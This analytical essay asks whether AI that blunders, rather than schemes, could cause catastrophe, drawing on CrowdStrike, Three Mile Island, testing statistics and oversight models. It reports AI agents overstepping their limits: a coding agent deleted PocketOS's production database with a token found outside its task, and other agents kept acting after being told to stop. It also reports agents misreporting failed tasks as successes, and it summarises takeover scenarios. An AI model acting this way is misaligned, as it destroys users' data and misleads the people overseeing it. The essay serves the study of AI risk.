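Copying also matters because it can make many systems fail at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to set drug doses, and each hospital's system has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one hospital a day will have a problem, and six or more will have one on the same day only about once every five years. The other hospitals can take the affected patients. Now suppose that all the hospitals run the same model and any fault affects every copy. About once every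 three years, all 1,000 will fail together. The average number of faults per day is the same in both cases, so a safety record that included only the average would not show the difference.

Buying models from several suppliers helps, though perhaps less than hoped. In Toloka's tests on business tasks, rival companies' models often failed the same tasks in the same way.

A fault can also spread to systems that did not have it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and thought systems were prone to them when they combined interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to stop or substitute something else. A university is complex but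 loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom shuts down the others. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually, not because they were common.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water, and about half the core melted.

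Simple arithmetic shows why coupling matters so much. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. If *r* is less than 1, the chain eventually dies out, and its average length is:

total failures = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

That gives 2 failures when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is greater than 1, the chain may keep growing until there is nothing left to break. Removing a little slack can therefore cause many more failures in a system where *r* was already close to 1, even if the first error is no worse.

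Something like this happened in North America in August 2003. A joint US-Canadian task force found that alarm software at an Ohio power company had stopped working without the operators' knowledge. They did not realise that several of their high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees. The remaining lines took on the extra load, and more of them shut down. About 50 million people lost power.

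Some researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. They attributed much of this safety record to training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. So coupling makes large accidents possible, but how often they happen also depends on the organisation.

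Whether people can undo the damage matters as much as how far it spreads. Airlines can reschedule a cancelled flight, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A released virus would be even harder to deal with, because it would keep replicating after the system that caused the release had shut down.

### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection settings that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

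CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, found that the template for the new settings had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had allowed any value in the last field, so the program had never needed a twenty-first value. The July update was the first to require a specific one. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

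CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed computers worldwide. Customers had given Falcon deep access to their machines and let it receive these files automatically. Spare Windows computers kept for emergencies could crash too, because they also ran Falcon. Hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres in the United States lost service. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the changes. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

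Falcon could not have planned to ground aircraft, so the case refutes any claim that disruption across many industries requires a skilled planner. No AI agent made the error, but an AI with the same access that updated every copy at once could fail in the same way.

Several things kept this from being a catastrophe. The update affected fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines, and none running macOS or Linux. The crashes were obvious, so technicians quickly knew which machines to fix. The update did not erase customers' data, and on many machines a technician could start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. This was slow, because someone often had to visit each machine, but CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that 97 per cent of Falcon installations of the affected type were running again by 25 July. Meanwhile, airlines kept planes on the ground and hospital staff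 used paper.

The CrowdStrike fault might have done more harm if it had been less visible. If the update had left the machines running but slowly corrupted their records, backups would have copied the errors, and staff might not have known which records to trust.

### When the defenders are incompetent

How much skill it takes to cause a disaster depends partly on how well people defend themselves. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, published in March 2026, Kendiukhov complains that most stories of AI takeover pit a brilliant AI against a reasonably competent civilisation. He thinks writers do this to persuade sceptics, who would otherwise object that people could just respond sensibly. He wants more attention paid to moderately superhuman systems that succeed because people respond badly.

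His evidence includes embarrassing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward during training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email account. The agent began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer. Another agent at Meta posted an answer without approval, and an employee who followed its advice accidentally gave colleagues access to sensitive data.

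The two Meta agents blundered, at least judging by these brief descriptions. In the OpenAI case, a person made the blunder, and the model then did very well at what the faulty reward had taught it to do. Kendiukhov's other two examples are weaknesses in Amazon's coding tools that an attacker could exploit, and complaints by a former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, about the company's security.

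The disasters he asks people to study resemble AI blunders even less. His nine examples include a government that orders a laboratory to drop its safety measures, companies that reject a safety technique because it would add 2 per cent to their costs, and people who openly help an AI whose goals are bad for humanity. He also imagines AI systems working with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus, slowly and partly in public, while nobody with the power to stop them does so. These systems are honest about their work and fairly good at it, and nearly all the incompetence is on the human side.

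Kendiukhov's post is therefore a good reply to the claim that an AI must be brilliant to cause a catastrophe, since a mediocre plan may work against an opponent who is careless enough. The post gives much less support to the idea that an AI could cause one with no plan at all. Human carelessness would still help a blunder spread, because people who ignore warnings about a hostile system may also ignore warnings about a faulty one.

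### What limits an accident

Most accidents do their worst damage close to where they start. A company whose AI deletes its database loses its own data, so it has good reason to fix the problem, and other companies can carry on working. But this incentive weakens when the harm falls on others. CrowdStrike's error cost its customers billions, and their passengers and patients suffered too. The amount a company can lose is also limited. For a firm worth $10 billion, an accident that costs the world $10 trillion is no worse financially than one that costs $10 billion, because either would bankrupt the firm.

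Defences can also keep an error from having its worst consequences. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material even though the operators misunderstood what was happening. Markets have trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments can and must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise. If three independent defences each stop nine errors out of ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them.

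The defences need to be independent because if the same AI model runs the equipment, monitors it and advises the emergency services, one misunderstanding could defeat all three. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices make a system more complex and can introduce failures of their own. Rules written after an accident, like the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash, help only if people can recover from the first accident.

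A reader of Kendiukhov's post suggested another limit. AI development needs chip factories, laboratories, electricity and a working internet. Many disasters would be big enough to disrupt these but too small to kill everyone, so an incompetent AI might stop AI progress before anything worse could happen. In the reader's example, AI systems become good at hacking but poor at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams and viruses, and hidden flaws in machine learning software let strangers steal computing power. People go back to paper, and factories mostly stop making chips.

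This is a reasonable argument that blunders are unlikely to cause extinction, especially if they build up gradually. But it is a poor argument that they won't cause a catastrophe, because losing the internet and most chip production would be catastrophic. It also doesn't apply to an accident that does all its harm at once.

### From one industry to civilisation

CrowdStrike's update is good evidence that a trivial error can disrupt many industries within hours. The 2003 blackout is good evidence that failures can spread from one company's equipment across a large region, in that case parts of eight US states and Ontario. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Most customers had it back by the next morning, so this blackout is evidence that a failure can spread widely but not that it can last long.

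Lasting harm on a national scale can also happen without anyone planning it. In 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine caused an explosion during a safety test, partly because they did not know about a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design. The authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people from their homes. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about a million people. Many poor families depended on a single variety of potato, whose plants were nearly genetically identical, and when a new disease arrived, the crop failed across the country. Government policy was responsible for part of the death toll. Both disasters count against the idea that only a skilled planner can do so much harm.

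The rest of the path to an AI catastrophe is conjecture. One AI system, or several that share a flaw, would have to control something a country cannot go without for long, such as its electricity, water or food distribution. An error would then have to damage equipment or records so badly that people could not simply restart everything, and get past any defences that did not depend on the same AI. No AI accident has yet met all these conditions.

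To harm civilisation as a whole, the failure would also have to reach most countries at about the same time. Otherwise the unaffected countries could send food, engineers and spare parts. Widespread use of a few AI models makes a simultaneous failure easier to imagine, and CrowdStrike's file did crash machines all over the world in little more than an hour. But people could fix those machines by restarting them and deleting one file. There is no comparable example of a software error that did permanent damage in many countries at once.

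## Does testing keep error-prone systems away from consequential work?

If an error-prone AI cannot seize power, it can do great harm only with power that people give it. In the selection version of the competence argument, people won't give it that power, because it would already have failed at less important work.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the paper-clip story by arguing that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings before an organisation let it make consequential decisions. A system that lacked common sense, they write, "would fail these earlier tests". They give the example of a robot asked to get paper clips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, they say, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Pinker makes the same point in his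 remark about handing control to an untested system.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations normally adopt technology through staged deployment, which means giving a system more consequential work only after it has done less consequential work well.

Their paper-clip example is about systems that misread commands. To prevent accidents in general, they rely mainly on commercial incentives, with safety regulation to fill the gaps. They expect badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. The testing argument extends to every kind of blunder only if tests on minor work reveal the errors that would matter in major work, and if systems get authority only after passing those tests.

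### What testing catches

There is good evidence that organisations are slow to trust AI with important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example in insurance or criminal justice. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none use the type of model behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave in every situation. Regulators also set limits. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

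Self-driving cars also took more than two decades to develop, because companies could only expand their road tests a little at a time. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned to play board games better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Safety also affected which companies survived. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor compare only four companies, but their explanation for the pattern is plausible, since a company without a licence cannot put its cars on the road.

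Testing works best against frequent errors. Suppose a company will use an AI system only if it completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious mistake. The table shows a system's chance of passing and the number of mistakes it would then make in a million similar tasks.

| True error rate | Chance of passing the test | Mistakes in the next million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
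| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

A system that makes a mistake once in 100 tasks has almost no chance of passing. That rules out the robot that steals paper clips, along with most of the absurd machines in the stories that Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor were answering. But a system that makes a mistake once in 10,000 tasks will usually pass, and a busy company could give it that many tasks in a day.

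The test also counts only the mistakes that someone notices, and a plausible wrong number in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than theft. In Toloka's tests of business tasks, agents reported success even when they had failed, so a company that relied on those reports would have recorded many failures as passes.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a test with no failures. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is:

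(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent. Solving e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the test has not shown that.

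If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the company would need 4.7 million trials instead of three million. If engineers then change the system to fix the fault, strictly speaking they should start counting again, because the old trials tested a different system. The same applies to new models, which AI developers release several times a year.

Software is easier to test than most machines because a company can run many copies at once. But GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes for each of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. At that speed, 1,000 copies working day and night would need 83 days to complete three million tasks. Checking the results would also take one person about 25 years, at one result a minute for eight hours each working day. Another AI could check them much faster, though it might misunderstand a task in the same way as the system being tested. If the checker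 missed half of all failures, the company would need twice as many trials to establish the same upper bound on the failure rate.

The more decisions a system will make, the lower its failure rate must be. After *n* clean trials, the bound allows an average of three failures in the next *n* decisions. To reduce that average to 0.01 failures across all the decisions the system will make, a company needs 300 clean trials for every decision. For example, a system that will make 1,000 decisions on which a city's water supply depends needs 300,000 clean trials. If one bad decision could poison the city, a few hundred successful decisions would be very weak evidence that the system could safely make a few hundred more.

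Aviation meets much stricter targets than this fairly well, which is consistent with the rule because engineers use other evidence besides trials. Showing by trials alone that a type of aircraft has fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 10,000 aircraft flying continuously for about 34 years. Engineers also analyse the design, test the parts separately and install backups. If two independent parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a million hours, and 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to support the figure for each part.

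The rule of three applies only to someone who has no evidence besides the trials. An engineer who understands why a valve works does not need to see it open three million times. AI developers have some evidence of this kind too, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. But nobody can yet explain a large AI model's behaviour as well as an engineer can explain a valve's. A second copy of the same model is also a poor backup, because it is likely to fail in the same situations as the first.

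### When the test is unlike the job

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If they don't, a company could run three million of them and learn little about the failures it cares about.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of this themselves. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned to use, among other things, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The old patient records Epic used for testing included this information, but it would not be available when a hospital needed a prediction. Testing the tool on more of the same records would only have made Epic more confident in its mistaken belief that the tool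 was accurate.

The two authors conclude that organisations have good reason to be cautious about complex models. That is fair, but Epic's tool had passed its earlier tests and hospitals were already using it on patients.

Low-stakes trials can also leave out the conditions in which a mistake would be most harmful. An AI that helps run a power grid might make one decision in 10,000 during an emergency, and get half of those wrong but all the others right. Its overall error rate would be one in 20,000, so it would have an 86 per cent chance of completing 3,000 ordinary trials without a mistake, and in most such tests it would never face an emergency. Grid operators already train on simulated emergencies, and engineers can test an AI the same way, but they can simulate only the kinds of emergency they have thought of. Microsoft apparently did not expect conversations with its early Bing chatbot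 to last more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved bizarrely in long ones.

Tests can also miss faults that appear only on larger jobs. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email, had first tried the agent on a test mailbox, where it worked properly, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The deletions started only after she moved it to her main mailbox. Yue wrote online that this mailbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of their conversation, and it lost her instruction to ask before acting. She had tested the agent first, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do, but the test mailbox was too small to reveal the fault.

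One reply is that each stage of a deployment should differ only slightly from the last. Yue could have moved to a mailbox twice the size, then to one twice as large again. Self-driving companies similarly started on easy roads and moved on to harder ones. This is good advice where intermediate stages exist and a failure at each stage is tolerable. It is harder to follow for a system that will manage a national emergency, because no one can safely create a series of gradually larger emergencies to test it in.

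Some companies also skip tests that they could easily run, as Knight Capital did with the old code behind its 2012 losses.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane called the best model on the market.

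The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers try out changes, when it found that a set of login credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do this, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including the power to delete live data.

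The agent then sent Railway a single deletion command. If the volume had been deleted through Railway's website, the company would have kept it for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but its programming interface carried out the command at once without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained both the live database and Railway's backups of it, so both disappeared. The most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old.

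On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, since it may be just a plausible story. But the guess fits the sequence of events, and the rules were real, some of them put in the project's settings by Crane.

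PocketOS suffered several days of disruption but, by the latest accounts, no permanent loss of data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that PocketOS was running again "with all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on its website. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that significant gaps remained, but both follow Crane's first account, from before Railway had finished its work.

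### How agents got access

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that somebody decides when a system is ready for more consequential work. At PocketOS, nobody decided that the agent was ready to work on the live database. It was working in the staging environment, where a cautious company would put it, but it found a password there that worked on everything else and moved from low-stakes to high-stakes work in the middle of a task.

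Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single workspace or project, but conceded that its website did not make these options obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the job needed. Either way, PocketOS gave an agent far more authority than it meant to.

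This was probably not unusual. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway used to serve mostly engineers, but many of its users now work through AI agents and have a much wider range of experience. Some of them let the agent do most of the work. A reader of the Tom's Hardware report said that many new programmers set their agents to approve every action automatically so they can work without interruption. These are one company's observations and one reader's opinion, so they can't show how common the practice is. But they describe people giving agents access because it is convenient, with no mention of a test the agents had to pass first.

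Restrictions on an agent can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted there was a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent.

More reports of agents destroying files appeared later in the year. In September, according to a since-deleted Reddit post covered by TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Claude Code finished ten of eleven repair jobs and then deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in 103 seconds by following links out of a test folder. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a Swedish newspaper's story about a lost season of a reality show. The broadcaster's investigation found human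 error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

### How much the accidents prove

The losses in these cases were small. PocketOS is a small company, and it had its data back within days. None of the accidents came close to disrupting an industry, let alone a country. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say they would expect this pattern, in which agents fail in minor settings and people respond by making them safer. Within a week, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and had begun to review how it presents its tokens.

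But these changes protect only Railway's customers. Another hosting company with the same weakness may not fix it until one of its customers loses a database.

Memorable stories such as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* are little help in estimating how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Suppose agents cause 10,000 serious deletions in a year. That is one deletion per 100,000 tasks if they carried out a billion tasks, but one per 100 if they carried out a million. The number of deletions is uncertain too. Companies have reasons to keep embarrassing accidents quiet, while funny or frightening stories can spread before anyone checks them, as the Swedish story did.

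Human engineers also delete databases by mistake. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) recounts how an engineer at the software company GitLab wiped its live database in January 2017 while trying to repair a copy. He noticed the mistake a second or two later. Several of GitLab's backup systems were unusable, and the company restored the database from a copy that someone had made six hours earlier for its staging environment. To know whether agents are more dangerous than engineers, we would need to compare how often each makes this kind of mistake in the same amount of work.

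The GitLab case also makes it harder to blame the PocketOS deletion on the model alone. A token restricted to web domains would have made the deletion impossible, and a 48-hour delay would have made it a minor problem. Backups that PocketOS could see and restore by itself would have kept it from disrupting Crane's Saturday. These measures work however unreliable the agent is, and they don't require three million trials.

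This suggests a better defence of the selection version. Organisations can limit what an untested agent can reach instead of relying on tests to find every rare error. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend following the computer-security principle of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task, and making consequential actions reversible. PocketOS's setup violated both recommendations, so the case is better evidence that people neglect these precautions than that the precautions don't work.

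Limits on agents get neglected partly because they reduce how much an agent gets done, as when it has to ask for every password. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem with the strictest limit, human approval of every action. They expect it to turn into rubber-stamping in most cases, or systems that require it to lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs and monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens. These measures slow the agent less, but an audit is also a test and can miss rare errors for the same reasons other tests do.

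Competition makes companies more likely to neglect precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation all cut corners on safety when other people suffered the consequences, until regulators held the companies responsible. In 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, but that the speed of adoption should be watched. They excluded military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures, so their argument doesn't cover some of the systems whose mistakes could kill the most people.

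## Why might accidents do most harm at middling reliability?

A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks will usually pass a long test, and the people who then work with it see it succeed day after day. According to the dangerous-middle reply, they end up checking it so little and trusting it with so much that its rare errors do more harm than a worse system's frequent ones.

In Arbital's example of robotic cars, the driver of a car that is right 99 per cent of the time has to grab the wheel every day, so she stays alert and keeps her driving skills sharp. If the car is right 100 per cent of the time, she can safely relax. A 99.99 per cent car would crash on one day in 100 if she never intervened, but watching it is so dull that her attention lapses and her driving gets rusty, and after a couple of months it crashes.

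These figures fit a car that makes about 100 decisions a day. In 100 days, the 99.99 per cent car makes one error and the 99 per cent car makes 100. If nobody watches the better car, the driver of the worse one has to catch more than 99 per cent of those errors to be safer. A driver who catches 95 of them will crash five times, compared with one crash in the better car. The example therefore works only if the driver of the worse car is nearly perfect, and Arbital gives no evidence that people are that good.

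In a 2018 blog post, *The valley of medium reliability*, the mathematician John D. Cook wrote that "Clumsy AI is not dangerous; pretty good AI is dangerous." He expected AI to follow a pattern he saw in GPS navigation and flood insurance. Early GPS navigation was wrong so often that people did not blindly trust it. It became dangerous when it was good enough for people to trust it when they shouldn't, and less dangerous as it improved further. In the flood example, people on flood plains have insurance because their mortgage companies require it, and people on mountain tops don't need it. Those most at risk live where a flood is possible but has not happened yet.

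Cook gives no figures for this, and one of his other examples counts against it. Hospitals have backup power even though power cuts are rare, because a cut could be disastrous. Rare failures don't always make people careless, at least when the danger is obvious and somebody is responsible for preparing.

The idea is older than modern AI. In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed accidents on automation with an "intermediate level of intelligence". Such automation could take over people's work but could not handle every abnormal situation or keep its operators properly informed. He recommended making it either less or more intelligent.

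### A simple model

The expected harm from a system's blunders depends on how much people entrust to it, how often it makes errors, and how many of those errors they miss:

expected harm per decision = *S* × *p* × *m*

Here *S* is the stakes (the harm from one uncaught error), *p* is the error rate and *m* is the miss rate. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up, but researchers do use the *p* × *m* part. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), for example, assumes that an AI-assisted worker's output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it.

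| System | Stakes (*S*) | Error rate (*p*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Trusted | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Near-perfect | 100 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The trusted system makes a hundredth as many errors as the watched one but does 50 times as much harm. People miss 500 times as large a share of its errors, and each missed error is ten times as bad. Nobody checks the near-perfect system, and people entrust even more to it, but it fails so rarely that its expected harm is no greater than the watched system's.

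Other numbers give quite different results:

| Assumptions | Watched | Trusted | Near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Stakes stay at 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 |
| Stakes stay at 1, and people miss 5% of the watched system's errors | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 |
| Stakes grow, and people miss 5% of the watched system's errors | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |

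If the stakes stay the same, the trusted system is only five times as harmful as the watched one. If people also miss 5 per cent of the watched system's errors, instead of 0.1 per cent, the peak disappears and every improvement in reliability makes people safer. If the stakes grow and people miss 5 per cent of the watched system's errors, the two systems are equally harmful.

The peak therefore depends heavily on people catching 999 out of 1,000 errors while the system is still bad, and they may catch far fewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command that researchers had slipped into an agent's requests for permission. If people miss 86 per cent of errors to begin with, complacency can increase the harm by only about 16 per cent, even if they come to miss every error.

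### When harm rises as errors fall

A lower error rate increases expected harm only if *S* × *m* rises by a larger factor than *p* falls. From the watched system to the trusted one, *p* falls 100-fold but *S* × *m* rises 5,000-fold, so expected harm rises 50-fold. From the trusted system to the near-perfect one, *p* falls 1,000-fold but *S* × *m* rises only 20-fold, so expected harm falls 50-fold.

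Complacency alone cannot keep harm rising, because *m* cannot exceed 1. If people start by missing one error in 1,000, complacency can multiply the harm by at most 1,000. Once errors are more than 1,000 times rarer, people are safer than they were at the start, even if nobody is watching.

Stakes have much more room to grow. An AI that starts out formatting spreadsheets might end up running a power grid, where an error could do millions of times as much harm. If people double the stakes every time the error rate halves, expected harm stays constant. If they triple the stakes each time, expected harm grows by half with each halving, and it falls only once they less than double the stakes each time.

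### Why people might miss more errors

It can be sensible to check a better machine less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft if checking takes time but a missed error costs more time later. In this model, someone who checks a faulty draft for *V* minutes finds the error with probability:

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. A worker who knows the AI's true error rate should keep checking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. At that point, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error is:

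κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

where *c* is the cost of a missed error and *R* is the cost of repairing one found in time. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. About 0.85 per cent of drafts then go out with an error, whether the AI made errors in 10 per cent of them or only 1 per cent. A better AI saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work any more accurate. Once the AI's own error rate is below 0.85 per cent, the worker should stop checking, and any further improvement in the AI does improve the finished work.

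In this model, harm stays level and then falls, so there is no peak. Making each missed error more harmful doesn't create one either. If a missed error loses 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the worker should check longer, and only 0.083 per cent of drafts will go out with an error. The expected loss from missed errors is about 5 minutes per draft in both cases.

Overtrust lets more errors through. Suppose an AI makes errors in 5 per cent of drafts but the worker thinks it does so in only 0.5 per cent. The worker won't check at all, and six times as many errors will get through as would if the worker knew the real rate. But a worker who always underestimates the error rate tenfold will miss even more errors with a less reliable AI. Harm peaks at middling reliability only if people judge bad systems fairly accurately and then overestimate them as they improve, as the driver does in Arbital's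 story.

Lijo also tested overtrust in an AI reviewer that checked short briefs written by another AI. When told that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the correct error rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none. This supports the link between overtrust and missed errors, but it can't show whether people overtrust systems of middling reliability, because Lijo supplied the false belief and the reviewer was an AI.

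Employees may also check too little because they don't bear the harm from errors they miss. Suppose a company pays a worker a dollar for each correct output. Careful checking earns the worker about a cent per task if the AI is wrong once in 100 times, but only a hundredth of a cent if it is wrong once in 10,000 times. Yin and her colleagues prove that, under simple payments of this kind, the pay needed to keep people checking equally hard grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes might slow this growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

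Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes how Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified this problem in earlier work. They found that a company might rationally either choose a less reliable AI, because it keeps people more engaged, or stop paying for careful checks and accept an occasional failure.

But a company can also pay for vigilance by deliberately putting errors into a small share of the AI's outputs and giving a bonus to workers who correct them, as Yin and colleagues propose. The reward for checking then depends on how often the company plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. If the planted errors look like real ones, workers have a reason to stay alert however good the AI becomes.

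Motivation is not enough if people have lost the skill to recognise an error. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn by dealing with an AI's failures and lose skill when they leave work to it. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay actively engaged in at least this share of the work:

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a failure teaches them and γ is how quickly unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, they need to be engaged in half the work when the AI fails once in ten times, but in 91 per cent of it when the AI fails once in 100 times. For radiology, the paper estimates that doctors would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI to keep their ability to read scans unaided. They could read fewer if they also learned something from checking the AI's correct answers.

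Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss things that rarely appear. Cook thinks AI failures also become stranger as they become less frequent. He once searched Amazon for a design book, slightly misremembering its title, and the top result was a massage machine. Anyone who looks at such a result can see it is wrong, but an automatic safeguard may not catch it if its designers expected human mistakes.

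Other errors may be hard to spot because people would make them too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person is right 80 per cent of the time and an AI 60 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 8 per cent of cases. If the person is wrong only when the AI is wrong too, both will be wrong in 20 per cent. Developers are likely to fix the errors that people notice most easily, so people could miss a larger share of the remaining errors even if they stayed just as attentive.

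Error rates alone are a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same final reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### How the stakes grow

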